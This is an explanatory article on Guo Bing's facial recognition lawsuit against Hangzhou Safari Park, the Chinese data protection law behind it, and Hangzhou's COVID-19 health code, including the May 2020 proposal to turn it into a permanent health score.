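# The Guo Bing facial recognition case and the Hangzhou health code

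## Hangzhou and Chinese data law in 2019 and 2020

Two disputes over personal data began within a year of each other in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. In October 2019, a law professor named Guo Bing sued Hangzhou Safari Park for making annual pass holders enter by face scan, in what Chinese media called the country's first facial recognition case. The second dispute concerned the health code, a green, yellow or red QR code used to control movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020, a city plan to make the code permanent and use it to score residents' health caused a public outcry. Lawyers and journalists still cite both disputes because they drew wide public attention in China to the limits of data collection shortly before the country passed its first general data protection statute in 2021.

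Hangzhou's main industry, technology, partly explains why the case and the health code both arose there. The e-commerce group Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, both have their headquarters in the city. Ant's system for paying by face debuted at a Hangzhou KFC in 2017, according to VICE's *Facial Recognition Is Running Amok in China. The People Are Pushing Back*. The city government also adopted this kind of technology early. From 2016 it worked with Alibaba on City Brain, a system that reads traffic cameras and adjusts traffic lights. In August 2017 Hangzhou became the seat of China's first internet court, which holds online hearings for disputes about online dealings. When officials wanted a health code in February 2020, a local company already had an app that residents used for payments.

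The lawsuit's connection to Hangzhou is looser, since by 2019 a zoo almost anywhere in China might have installed a face scanner. The link is the plaintiff, Guo, who taught at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in the city and researched the digital economy and law. China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) describes the suit as to some extent deliberate.

### Face scanning by 2019

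By the end of 2019, China had face scanners in airports, hotels, railway stations, shopping centres, colleges and housing compounds. *In Depth* (2019), a report by the Beijing business magazine Caixin, cites an estimate that the market would grow from 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in 2018 to 12 billion in 2019. An AFP report in Hong Kong Free Press mentions toilets at tourist sites that release paper only after a face scan. From December 2019, the government required a face scan from anyone registering for a mobile phone service.

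People often did not know that cameras around them used facial recognition. In the Changning district of Shanghai, Caixin found facial recognition cameras behind the advertising projectors in residential lifts. Some building managers had accepted them free in exchange for advertising space, and the cameras turned out to belong to a municipal "smart city" project. Protests sometimes stopped such plans. A high school in Maanshan, in Anhui province, had planned to film pupils in class and show on a screen who was asleep or on the phone, but dropped the plan after pupils posted pictures of the equipment boxes and protested. In September 2019 the Beijing Youth Daily exposed a website selling the facial information of up to 2,000 people, with 50 to 100 pictures of each.

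*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports an online survey on facial recognition, conducted in four countries in August and September 2019, before Guo sued. Of the 1,628 respondents in China who had heard of the technology, 67% accepted it somewhat or strongly and 9% opposed it. Acceptance was 50% in the United Kingdom, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. But only 17% of the Chinese respondents accepted private companies managing such systems, compared with 60% for the central government. The survey recruited people through mobile apps and websites, so its Chinese sample resembles the country's internet users, who are somewhat younger than the population as a whole.

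A Chinese think tank, the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, surveyed 6,152 people in October and November 2019. According to Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*, 80% feared that their data would leak, more than 73% wanted an alternative to providing facial information, and 83% wanted a way to see or delete it. Between 60% and 70% still called the technology convenient and safe. The survey overlapped with the first news of Guo's lawsuit, which may have increased the share of worried answers. Even so, the two surveys are compatible, since many people liked the technology but distrusted the businesses that would hold their data. In a 2021 Beijing News survey, 87.46% of 1,515 respondents opposed facial recognition in commercial zones, according to SCMP. That result is consistent with the earlier distrust, but it comes from a different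 pollster and so cannot prove a trend.

### How a face scanner at a gate works

A scanner can recognise only people who have been enrolled. For enrolment, a camera takes a photograph, or staff load one they already have. Software then finds the face, straightens it and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a template, a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person produce nearly the same list and pictures of different people produce very different ones. A business that photographed its customers for some other reason can later make templates from those photographs without asking the customers to come back.

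At the gate the camera takes a fresh picture, and the software computes a second template and compares it with the stored one. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*, taken as vectors:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two pictures of the same face get a score *s* close to 1. The gate opens if *s* reaches a threshold the operator chooses. A high threshold keeps strangers out but turns away some genuine pass holders, for instance when they have changed their glasses or the light is poor. A low threshold turns away fewer pass holders but lets some strangers in.

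Facial recognition systems can compare faces in two ways. In identity verification, the visitor presents a card or gives a name, and the system checks the face against that one record. In identification, the system searches all its stored faces to find out who the visitor is, without a card or name. Identification is harder because every record searched adds a chance of a false match. If a stranger's face wrongly passes the threshold once in 100,000 comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 10,000 records is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. Operators therefore need a stricter threshold for identification, but they do not need the visitor's cooperation, so a hidden camera can do it.

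Leaked facial data is harder to replace than a leaked password because people can't change their faces. An operator can cancel a stolen template and compute a different one, and a template made by one vendor's network is usually useless in another's. But researchers have rebuilt recognisable faces from templates, and the original photographs, which businesses often keep as well, work with any system. Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China* reports that in 2020 police in Guangxi arrested an estate agent on suspicion of stealing more than 10 million yuan from homeowners. The agent had allegedly scanned their faces to unlock their accounts on a government property app.

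### The law available to a plaintiff

In 2019 no Chinese statute dealt specifically with facial information. Guo's lawyer, Ma Ce, told VICE that consumers therefore had to frame a complaint about biometric data as a breach of contract or an infringement of individual rights.

Contract law was the simplest basis for a claim. An annual pass is a contract, neither side may change its terms alone, and a party that breaks it must perform it, remedy the breach or pay for the loss. But such a claim is narrow, because a court can decide what the business promised one customer without deciding whether the business may scan faces at all. The loss on a zoo ticket is also small.

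The Consumer Rights Protection Law (*中华人民共和国消费者权益保护法*, National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2013) gave consumers more legal protection. Under Article 29, a business that collects personal information must state its purpose, method and scope, obtain the consumer's consent, and keep the data secure. Article 26 makes unfair standard terms void, including those posted on a notice at the business's premises. If a business infringes a consumer's data rights, Article 50 lets the consumer demand that it stop, apologise and pay compensation. For fraud, Article 55 adds three times the price paid, with a minimum of 500 yuan.

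The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, covered similar ground for "network operators", a category broad enough that Guo placed the park in it. DigiChina's *Translation*, from a Stanford University project, gives the text as it stood in 2019. Article 41 required operators to publish their rules, obtain consent and collect nothing unrelated to the service. Article 42 forbade them to pass data on without consent and obliged them to report leaks. Article 43 let individuals demand deletion, but only where the operator had broken the law or its agreement with them, so a customer who had simply changed their mind had no claim. Regulators could fine an offender up to ten times its unlawful gains, or up to 1 million yuan if there were none. (Legislators amended the law in 2025, and the current text, which CSET has translated, numbers its articles differently.)

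The most detailed rules on biometric data were in the source with the least legal force, a national standard called the Personal Information Security Specification. CSIS's *Coming into Focus* points out that the Cybersecurity Law mentions biometric data only in its definitions. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the standard's original version, which took effect in May 2018, biometric data counts as sensitive personal information, meaning data whose leak or misuse can easily harm a person. A business should collect it only with explicit consent, given freely and with full knowledge, and should store a summary instead of the raw biometric record. It should not deny customers the core service because they refuse an additional function. The standard also waives consent for matters directly related to public health, an exception clearly relevant to the health code.

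But compliance with the standard was voluntary. IAPP's *Old rules, new specification for data protection in mainland China* explains that the "T" in its "GB/T" number marks a recommended standard. Companies still could not ignore it, because regulators were likely to audit them against it, as Inside Privacy's *China Issues New Personal Information Protection Standard* (2018) noted. It was harder for a plaintiff to use the standard, because a judge had to be persuaded to read it into the vaguer wording of a statute.

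The Civil Code came between the two disputes and the later legislation. The National People's Congress adopted it on 28 May 2020 by 2,879 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *2020 NPC Session* (2020), and it took effect on 1 January 2021. Article 1034 lists biometric information, health information and whereabouts as personal information (China Justice Observer, *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China*, 2020), which covers the data at issue in both disputes. Articles 1035 to 1038 repeat the duties of consent, openness, deletion and security, and apply them to all who process personal information, whether or not they run a network. Article 1039 requires state bodies to keep the personal information they learn confidential. Article 1036, however, exempts processors from civil liability for reasonable acts that protect the public interest.

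### "Lawful, legitimate and necessary"

All these statutes require anyone who collects personal information to do so in a way that is lawful, legitimate and necessary (合法、正当、必要), but none of them defines these three words. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had already used the same wording in Article 5 of its 2013 rules for telecoms and internet companies, the *电信和互联网用户个人信息保护规定*.

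In *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*, an analysis of the judgments in Guo's case, Lao Dongyan (2022) takes lawfulness to concern compliance with legal form, legitimacy to concern the purpose (which has to be specific, clear and reasonable), and necessity to concern the means. Lao, a Tsinghua University law professor who had fought a face scanner at her own housing compound, is hardly neutral, but the 2017 standard supports her reading of necessity. It calls for a "direct relationship" between the data and the service, which it explains as meaning that the service could not function without the data. A courier needs an address to deliver a parcel, but staff at a gate can admit a pass holder by checking an identity card instead of scanning a face.

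On the rival reading, a means is necessary if it serves the purpose noticeably better than the alternatives, for example by shortening a queue. Almost any face scanner would pass this test, whereas Lao's would rule out nearly every scanner at a leisure venue. The choice of test matters more if consent cannot make an unnecessary scan acceptable, which Lao infers from Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law because it lists consent alongside the three-part test. A court that treats consent as nearly sufficient will barely consider whether the scan was necessary.

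In 2019, no statute specified whether a business could require a face scan for entry, whether a photograph on file already counted as facial information, or who had to prove that stored data was safe. Sixth Tone later wrote that Chinese law prohibits the compulsory collection of facial data. That is a fair inference from the consent rules, but no legal provision at the time explicitly contained such a ban.

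### Courts, precedent and public interest lawsuits

A Chinese civil case normally ends after two instances. According to Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025), most cases begin in a basic people's court, usually that of an urban district or county, and an intermediate people's court's decision on appeal is final. A losing party may still ask a higher court for a retrial, an exceptional review of a final judgment, but the court may refuse if it sees no valid reason. If it does, the party can ask the procuratorate, the state prosecution service, to press for a retrial. According to China Justice Observer's *2+1+1* (2019), this second request is even less likely to succeed.

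China has a civil law system, as Sinoblawg's *China Civil Judicial System* (2021) notes, and one court's judgment does not bind another. Judges read each other's decisions, and the Supreme People's Court selects some as guiding cases for lower courts to consult, but a court in another province could have decided against Guo on identical facts. To set general rules, the Supreme People's Court can issue a judicial interpretation, a set of numbered provisions on how to apply a statute, which lower courts must follow. It can do this without a particular lawsuit before it, and it issued an interpretation on facial recognition in 2021.

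The other way for a case to cover more than a single customer is a public interest lawsuit, which prosecutors or approved bodies bring on behalf of the public. Article 47 of the consumer law allows the China Consumers Association and its provincial counterparts to sue over harm to large numbers of consumers. Lawmakers debating the 2013 amendment reportedly focused on this provision, according to *Amendments to Consumer Protection Law Allows for Public Interest* (2014) by the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. Prosecutors gained a similar power in 2017, but the statute named environmental damage and food and drug safety and did not mention personal information.

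Guo first tried this route by sending the park's text message to a friend in a prosecutor's office. The friend answered that such a suit would need a very solid legal basis, and in 2019 there was little legislation to provide one. Guo told Sixth Tone that American-style class actions are not available in China. His remaining option was to sue in his own name under the contract for his zoo pass.

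## Guo Bing's lawsuit against Hangzhou Safari Park

In April 2019, Guo paid 1,360 yuan for an annual pass for himself and his wife so he could take his child to the park at weekends. The couple agreed to enter by fingerprint. They gave the park their names, identity card numbers and fingerprints, and staff photographed them. The park did not tell Guo that it might use the photographs for facial recognition, and this omission later counted against it in court.

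The park then decided to replace fingerprint entry with face scans. According to Lao's 2022 article, the park announced the change in a notice on its premises and texted pass holders in July about activating face entry. It shut the fingerprint gates in October. On 17 October, Guo received another message warning that pass holders who had not registered their faces could not enter as normal.

Guo complained on WeChat about the message and then went to the park, where he told Sixth Tone that staff were scanning visitors' faces with their phones. According to Zuo in *Chinese professor sues wildlife park after it introduces facial recognition*, he feared that someone could use the new system to "steal" his identity. He asked for his money back. The park refused, although *Law professor challenges facial recognition technology* (Law Society of Ireland, 2019) reports that it refused only a full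 refund. On 28 October, eleven days after the second message, he sued in the Fuyang District People's Court in Hangzhou.

### What Guo asked for

Guo wanted the court to:

- declare void the parts of the park's notice and messages that made fingerprint and face scans compulsory;
- order the park to delete his personal information, with a third party present as a witness;
- treat the park's conduct as fraud as well as breach of contract;
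- make the park repay the pass fee and his travel costs.

His lawyer, Ma Ce, told Wu (2021) that they relied on contract law, the consumer law, the Cybersecurity Law and national standards. Little money was at stake, and a finding of fraud could have added only 4,080 yuan, three times the price of the pass. Shen reports in *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* that Guo told the Southern Metropolis Daily he was suing to fight the abuse of facial recognition and did not care about compensation.

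Guo mainly objected to the rule that pass holders must scan their faces. He called it an "overlord clause", a Chinese expression for a one-sided term that a business imposes on its customers, and hoped that a judgment against it would deter other venues. The first item on his list, a declaration that the rule was void, mattered most to him because it could have helped every pass holder, while deletion and a refund would settle only his own dispute. The park confined its defence to its service contract with him.

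### The Fuyang judgment

The Fuyang court took more than a year to decide the case, (2019) Zhe 0111 Min Chu No. 6971, and gave judgment on 20 November 2020. Lao writes that the court's adjudication committee, an internal body for difficult cases, discussed the judgment, and that the court held a separate meeting with experts on the right to deletion.

The judges reasoned that Chinese law allows businesses to collect consumers' personal information but regulates how they handle it. When a business collects data, it must have the consumer's consent, and the collection must be lawful, legitimate and necessary. The business must then keep the data safe and take responsibility for any leak. The court found that letting pass holders in faster was a lawful, legitimate and necessary purpose.

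The court then treated the fingerprints and the face scans differently because Guo had agreed only to the fingerprints. The park had prominently notified buyers that they would have to give fingerprints, and Guo had bought the pass, supplied his prints and used them to enter several times. The park introduced face scans later, and he had not accepted them. It had therefore broken the contract by changing the method of entry on its own while the pass was still valid. According to China Justice Observer's summary of the judgment, *Guo Bing v Hangzhou Wildlife World* (another translation of the park's name), the notice and messages about face scans never became part of the contract and had no legal effect on Guo.

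The parties had agreed on fingerprint entry, which did not require pictures of the couple's faces, so the court held that the park went beyond what was necessary when it photographed them in April 2019. It ordered the park to delete Guo's facial information, including the photographs.

It also awarded him 1,038 yuan: 678 yuan for the lost benefit of the contract and 360 yuan for travel. The 678 yuan is almost exactly the price of 182 days of a 1,360-yuan annual pass, so the court seems to have compensated him for the half-year he could not use. It rejected his other claims, including the fraud claim and his requests for a full refund and deletion of the fingerprints. It declined to declare the face scan notice void, reasoning that the notice did not bind Guo and he therefore had no direct legal interest in it.

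*看动物刷人脸？“第一案”判了！* (2020), in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, pointed out that the judgment solved only Guo's own problem and left open whether scanning visitors' faces was lawful. Lao was milder then than she later became. She told Zhang (2020), in *Court orders park to pay compensation*, that the judgment taught the public that businesses must have users' agreement before collecting biometric data.

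### The appeal and the refused retrial

Both sides appealed. Wang Yuwei and Li Sixiao, lawyers at the firm Guantao, write in *第一案之后* that Guo objected to the court's refusal to void the notices and to its reading of the "lawful, legitimate and necessary" test. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held a public hearing on 29 December 2020, according to China Daily's *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case* (2021), and ruled on 9 April 2021 in case (2020) Zhe 01 Min Zhong No. 10940.

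The appeal court upheld the award and the order to delete Guo's facial information, and also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints. The park had stopped using fingerprint entry, so it no longer had a reason to keep them. This went further than the Fuyang judgment, because Guo had validly agreed to give his fingerprints. The appeal judges held that his agreement did not entitle the park to keep them once the purpose for collecting them had gone.

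The court used stronger language about biometric data in general than the Fuyang judges had. It described such data as sensitive personal information, closely tied to a person's body and behaviour. It said that leaks or misuse could lead to discrimination or endanger someone's safety or property, so businesses should handle the data with particular caution.

The court also explained more fully why the photographs had to be deleted. The park said it had never turned them into facial recognition data. The judges replied that the park had wanted to use them for a purpose it had not disclosed when it took them, which failed the legitimacy part of the test. They added that the park's messages urging Guo to activate face entry showed it might well infringe his interests in his facial features. This reasoning deals sensibly with the technical difficulty that a photograph is not yet a template. Wang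 and Li had argued after the first judgment that a photograph should count as biometric data only if software can extract facial features from it and the holder means to use it to recognise someone. The photographs of Guo arguably met both conditions before anyone had processed them.

The appeal court rejected the rest of Guo's claims. He told Wu that he was very disappointed and would seek a retrial. The Zhejiang High People's Court refused a retrial in case (2021) Zhe Min Shen No. 2672. Lao gives no date for the refusal, but it came before her article appeared in the first issue of *Global Law Review* for 2022.

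### Why the courts did not rule on compulsory scanning

The outcome depended on whether Guo had agreed to enter by face scan. Guo told Sixth Tone in April 2021 that he and the park both accepted that he had, and that "only the court denied there was consent". He said he might not have appealed again if the law had been the only problem, because the law on facial recognition was vague, but he thought the judges had got the facts wrong.

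Although Guo objected to face scans, he insisted that he had consented to one because the judges would then have had to decide whether face entry was a valid term of his contract, and so whether the park could legitimately make scanning a condition of entry. Without an agreement, the park had merely broken its promise of fingerprint entry, and the court could award damages without deciding that question. An agreement would also have helped the park against the charge of breach, which may be why it took the same position as Guo.

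Guo's insistence that he had consented is harder to reconcile with his complaint to Wu that the park had taken his facial data through "deceptive means" and without telling him. He may have meant that he had formally agreed, but without the information needed to make his agreement valid. On that view, the contract contained a face scan term, and the court should have struck it out.

Press accounts disagree on whether Guo registered his face. Zhang, China Daily and China Justice Observer write that he refused. But Cao (2021), in *Focus tightens on facial recognition*, writes that he complied, and quotes him as saying "I was forced to do this". Cao's version fits Guo's claim that there was consent. Refusal better fits the courts' finding and the park's statement that it had not converted his photograph into facial recognition data. Refusal is more likely because three of the four accounts report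 it, though the two China Daily reports draw on the same court statement and are hardly independent.

The courts could arguably have reached the larger question anyway. The consumer law's rule on unfair terms extends to posted notices, and this one affected Guo whether or not it bound him, because the fingerprint gates were shut. Lao complains that the judges would not consider whether the notice was an invalid attempt to change a standard contract, and that they even treated it as effective for other pass holders. But a civil court ordinarily decides only the dispute between the parties, and Guo had already won on the point that the notice did not bind him. Guo suspected that the courts were being cautious. He told Sixth Tone that a ruling on compulsory scanning would have affected many businesses, and that courts tend to be conservative with such a contentious technology.

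### Lao Dongyan's criticisms

In her 2022 article, Lao credits both courts with recognising that a person can demand deletion when a business has broken the law or a contract. She then makes six criticisms of the judgments, which she treats together because their reasoning is largely the same.

She first objects that the courts treated Guo's biometric data as a mere interest when they should have recognised a right. This limited the case to breach of contract and excluded infringement, for which the park would have been liable whatever the contract said. To support such a right, she cites Article 14 of the consumer law, which gives consumers a right to have their personal information protected, and the Criminal Law, which lists the misuse of such information among offences against the person. Her legal argument is persuasive, but her account of the facts is less so. She assumes that the park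 extracted facial data without consent, but in the passage she quotes from the appeal judgment, the court records the park's denial and finds only a risk of harm.

Lao's criticism of how the courts understood consent is stronger. The courts relied on the prominent notice about fingerprints and on Guo's cooperation. She argues that the notice mentioned no risks and left out much of what Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law and the 2017 national standard required a business to explain, such as how it would use the data and how long it would keep them. A customer may therefore provide a fingerprint without understanding enough to consent.

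The courts added that Guo had a choice, because he could have bought single tickets at 220 yuan each. His pass for two cost 1,360 yuan, which the couple would have recovered on their fourth visit together, so single tickets were a poor substitute for a family that meant to come at weekends. Lao argues that an annual pass is cheaper per visit because it is tied to one person, not in exchange for the customer's biometric data. The park therefore needs to check who is using the pass, but in her view it should accept any reliable proof of identity.

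She objects that the courts left the park to carry out the deletion order by itself and ignored Guo's request for a third-party witness. Without a witness, she says, the right to deletion is like a cake drawn on paper. Guo could not inspect the park's database or know whether a copy survived in a backup. A witness would have cost little, and neither judgment, as she describes it, gives a reason for refusing one.

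Lao and China Justice Observer disagree most clearly about the lawful, legitimate and necessary test. The Fuyang court thought biometric entry passed the test because it identified pass holders and sped up admission. The appeal court cited its accuracy and convenience. Lao reads necessity more strictly and argues that a slightly shorter queue cannot justify the risk of leaks and misuse when staff could check identity cards.

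China Justice Observer reads the same judgments more favourably, as proof that courts will examine legitimacy and necessity even after a customer has consented. The order to delete the fingerprints supports this reading, because the park lost on that point despite Guo's consent. The reading fits the original collection less well. The Fuyang court found the photographs unnecessary only because the parties had agreed on fingerprints, so on its reasoning a customer who agreed to face entry might have no complaint about necessity. Neither court asked whether a less intrusive check would have worked as well. The favourable reading therefore holds for how long a business may keep biometric data, but not for whether it may demand the data in the first place, where Lao is right.

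Lao also argues that nothing in the result reflects the appeal court's call for caution with biometric data, since the judges accepted a low standard of consent, a broad reading of necessity and an expensive alternative. This is a little unfair, because the court did rely on the sensitivity of the data when it explained why the park had to delete the photographs. Her last criticism is that the courts expected Guo to prove that the park had stored or used his data improperly, and presumed that its security was adequate when he could not. That follows the usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. But only the park knew how it stored the data, and the Cybersecurity Law made the business responsible for security, so there was a good case for making the park produce the evidence.

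Her wider complaint is about incentives. Guo spent more than 17 months obtaining two judgments and won 1,038 yuan. She writes that a customer in his position would sensibly give in, while a business would learn that losing meant little more than deleting the data and paying modest compensation. Others put more weight on the publicity. According to Shen, state media told people that they could now "bravely say no to facial recognition". China Justice Observer thought Guo had achieved his purpose by starting a national discussion. The legal commentary *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* describes the case more narrowly, as arguably a deletion request that came too early for the Personal Information Protection Law.

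### What the park did, and what Guo wanted next

The park stopped requiring face scans long before either judgment. By 11 November 2019, two weeks after Guo sued, it was letting visitors choose between fingerprints and face scans, according to the Law Society of Ireland. CPO Magazine also reports that it kept the face scanners but brought back fingerprint entry as an alternative. These reports are hard to reconcile with the appeal court's reason for ordering Guo's fingerprints deleted, which was that the park had stopped using fingerprints. The court may have been considering only the October 2019 closure.

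In April 2021, a Sixth Tone reporter posing as a customer tested the policy. A staff member first said that anyone buying an annual pass had to use face entry, but when the reporter asked whether they could register without a scan, the answer was "OK". So, at least that day, visitors could avoid the scan if they knew to ask. Staff no longer scanned faces with their phones. The park declined an interview. Guo called the park's talk of more choice empty, and said that if its policy continued, an order to delete his own data was "basically a waste of paper".

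By then Guo had concluded that prosecutors should bring public interest lawsuits against businesses that misused the technology, rather than leaving individuals to sue. His own lawsuit had taken a great deal of time and energy, he told Sixth Tone, even though he was a law professor who studied the subject. Many people who worried about their data might not know how to file a suit.

He also thought that the Civil Code had given prosecutors the legal basis they lacked in 2019. In March 2021, prosecutors in Jiangmen, in southern China, started a public interest case against housing compounds that had collected residents' facial data without explaining how they would store and use it. Guo noted that prosecutors in many places had acted quickly after the state broadcaster CCTV exposed shops that secretly scanned customers' faces.

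In May 2021 Guo told Cao that he was optimistic about a new hearing in his own case, and that he still needed a court to clarify whether his contract with the park covered facial recognition. The High Court's refusal left that question unanswered.

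## The Hangzhou health code and the plan to make it permanent

Guo's lawsuit was still before the Fuyang court when Hangzhou began collecting far more data about its residents than the park had requested. In early February 2020 the city was under strict quarantine, and employers wanted their workers back after the New Year holiday. Across China, neighbourhood staff were checking people through home visits and paper passes, which was slow and could spread the virus. Hangzhou replaced much of this work with the health code.

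### The launch in February 2020

*How Alibaba built China's health code* (Yun, 2020), an admiring article from an engineers' social media account, gives a chronology. On 3 February, Hangzhou's Yuhang district asked Alibaba's cloud, office software and payment teams to build an early version. Three days later the city's Communist Party secretary, Zhou Jiangyong, proposed a citywide platform with personal health codes, so that businesses could reopen. Yuhang's version opened on 7 February, and 269,000 people registered within a day. A code for company employees followed on 8 February.

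Sources date the citywide launch to either 9 or 11 February. CSIS's *China’s Novel Health Tracker* gives 9 February. Ma and Yang (2020), in *Zhejiang hopes QR code system can help curb virus*, reported on the morning of 12 February that the system had started on Tuesday, 11 February. The 11th is the better date for the code that all residents and arrivals needed. The 9th may refer to a trial version, or to Shenzhen, where Tencent launched its own code that day.

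The city government commissioned the code, Alibaba's engineers built much of the software, and Ant's Alipay carried it as a mini-app, so residents did not have to download a new app. The police were also involved. Echowall's *Old regime new tech* reports that the official media credit Zhong Yi, a technology officer in Hangzhou's police force, with inventing the code. Yun's article does not mention the police.

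The code spread quickly, and by mid-April Alibaba was hosting versions for more than 200 cities and Tencent for more than 300, according to *When red is unlucky* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020). Local governments ran them separately, and at first some cities did not accept each other's codes.

### From the form to the colour

A resident opened Alipay, scanned a QR code and agreed to provide personal information. According to the Hangzhou foreign affairs office's *A Quick Guide to Apply for 'Hangzhou Health Code'* (2020), the user then answered questions about their health and whereabouts, submitted the form and received a colour. Such forms asked for the user's name, national identity number, home address, health, and travel over the previous 14 days, according to *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* (2021), an academic analysis of the code.

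Early state media reports said that the colour depended on these answers, but the system also used data from transport operators, telecoms companies and hospitals. An official web page gave three possible reasons for a yellow or red code: contact with an infected person, a visit to a badly affected area, or symptoms reported on the form. The colours had these effects:

- Green allowed free movement around the city.
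- Yellow meant seven days of quarantine, at home or in a group facility. The code turned green once the user had reported normal health for seven days in a row.
- Red meant the same for 14 days.

Residential compounds, companies and restaurants posted their own QR codes at the entrance. Visitors scanned these with Alipay, which then displayed their personal code for the guard to check. *Health QR codes in full effect in Hangzhou* (Ma, 2020) reports that buses, taxis and the subway also required a green code, and that people without smartphones could show paper documents. No law required anyone to register, but a person without a code could hardly shop or commute. By 15 February the city had issued 6.51 million codes.

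The difficult cases concerned indirect exposure. An Alibaba product manager told Yun that the team had to decide how to treat someone who had driven nonstop through Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, and someone who had slept there in their car. The team also had to decide whether one suspected case should turn a whole apartment complex red.

From 15 February, residents could ask the city to review the accuracy of their code, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou health QR code system to be promoted national wide* (2020). But people found it hard to challenge a colour because nobody had published the full rules. The New York Times' *In Coronavirus Fight, China Gives Citizens a Color Code, With Red Flags* (2020) describes Leon Lei, whose code turned red for no reason he knew of the day before he drove back to Hangzhou. Officers turned him away at two motorway exits and let him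 through at a third. Another user's code turned red for a day, and the support hotline could not tell her why. She still thought the system made sense during an epidemic.

### Data sent to the police

The New York Times also analysed the software's code. As soon as a user granted access to personal data, a part of the program labelled "reportInfoAndLocationToPolice" sent the user's location, city and an identifying number to a server. Each scan at a checkpoint also appeared to send the user's location, which would let the authorities reconstruct the user's movements. The software did not notify users of its connection to the police.

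This analysis covers only what the phone sent, so it does not show who ran the server, whether police officers looked at the data, how long anyone kept it or whether the police influenced the colours. The newspaper wrote only that the system "appears" to share information with the police. But the label is good evidence of what the programmers intended, and the state news agency Xinhua had described the police as an important partner in developing the system.

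Ant's general counsel, Leiming Chen, replied that the company required outside developers to follow its privacy rules and obtain users' consent. Ant declined to explain how the system worked, saying the government controlled both the rules and the data. Ant did not deny in either statement that the phone sent the data. Users who did not know about the police could not give informed consent to sharing data with them. Lao later found a similar weakness in the park's fingerprint notice.

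By April the technology companies were telling Elegant and Chandler that they merely hosted the apps and knew nothing about the algorithms. Alibaba's denial is hard to believe, because its own engineers described to Yun how they wrote the rules for Hubei in a matter of hours. When the Hangzhou code failed during the morning rush on 6 May, an Alipay employee suggested that a recent upgrade was to blame. *Health pass app has momentary failure* (Ma, 2020) describes Alipay as the system's developer and operator. Most probably officials decided who counted as a risk, and the companies' staff turned those decisions into software.

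### Did the code work?

The best evidence on the code's effects comes from Xiao (2021), in *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic*. Between February and the end of March 2020, 322 Chinese cities introduced health codes on different dates. Xiao used the delays to compare cities that already had a code with cities that did not yet have one, by estimating this equation:

Y_it = α_i + β_t + Σ_k γ_k · 1{t − E_i = k} + ηX_it + ε_it

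*Y* is the outcome in city *i* in week *t*, and *E* is the week the city launched its code. The terms α and β remove fixed differences between cities and shocks common to all of them. *X* controls for the movement of people within the city and the city's official emergency level. Each γ measures how much cities *k* weeks from their launch differed from the others. Before launch, the differences were close to zero, as they should be if the cities were on similar paths.

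Xiao used nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from factories and vehicles, to measure economic activity. Four weeks after launch, nitrogen dioxide levels were 24% higher than in the comparison cities. Infection growth fell by about 70% after roughly two weeks. The arrival of infected travellers also had about half as much effect on the number of local cases.

Xiao then used these results in an epidemic model, which suggested that the codes saved more than 200,000 lives and 0.5% of GDP in 2020. In the model, the codes detected only 53% of infections, but they were valuable because they were cheap and immediate, and because guards could see them. In a version where only the phone's owner saw the warning and 40% of those warned stayed at home, there were 16,000 more deaths and about 65% less economic benefit.

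These estimates have several weaknesses. Cities chose when to launch, perhaps when they were about to reopen or were improving their testing, and the two controls capture such changes only roughly. Xiao therefore ran a second test, which predicted how early each city would launch from how popular digital finance was there in 2018. But digital finance is also more common in richer cities, which may have recovered faster for other reasons. This test implies that nitrogen dioxide would be 3.3 times higher in a city that launched at the start than in one that never launched. That is implausible, because emissions had fallen by only 40%, so a full recovery would have raised them by about two-thirds.

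Hangzhou is a poor example of the code's success, although Xiao uses it as one. The city had 169 cases by 9 February and only four more in the next three weeks. Xiao's model allows 14 days between infection and confirmation, so transmission in Hangzhou must have nearly stopped before the code could have had much effect. The estimate of 200,000 lives saved is even weaker, because it comes from a simulation in which infections rise from March to the end of 2020, apparently without officials bringing back lockdowns. The study supports the claim that the codes helped cities reopen more safely, but not a precise count of lives saved.

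The code also caused many unnecessary quarantines. By 24 February more than 50 million people in Zhejiang had codes, and 1.8% of them, about 900,000, were yellow or red. Xiao puts the infected share of the population at around 0.002%, or 1,000 people in 50 million. If the code caught 53% of those infected, only about one in 1,700 people with a yellow or red code was infected. The tradeoff was reasonable in February 2020 because a general lockdown would have confined far more healthy people, but that justification depended on the emergency.

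### The proposal of May 2020

Officials soon looked for other uses for the code. In April the city upgraded it so that patients could use it to book, pay and collect medicine, according to Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou health code system streamlines hospital procedures* (2020). Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou Party secretary urges city to expand use of health codes* (2020) reports that on 14 May Zhou urged the city to consider using the code in the long term and stressed data security. On 22 May, Sun Yongrong, the director of the Hangzhou Municipal Health Commission, presented a design for a permanent version.

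The new code would combine medical records, check-up results and daily habits into a score from 0 to 100. It would replace the three colours with a gradient from red to green and rank residents against each other. The South China Morning Post describes a mock-up, published by the commission, of a resident with 88 points, a turquoise code and a rank of 2,880. Walking 15,000 steps adds 5 points and sleeping for 7.5 hours adds 1. Drinking 200 millilitres of baijiu, a strong spirit, subtracts 1.5 points, and smoking five cigarettes subtracts 3.

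Together these four habits add only 1.5 points, and the mock-up does not show where the other 86.5 come from. Its points for a long walk more than offset the deductions for the baijiu and the cigarettes. The rank is out of 13.6 million residents, although the city's official population was 10.36 million, and it would place a person with 88 points in the top 0.03%. The numbers look like placeholders chosen before anyone had worked out a formula.

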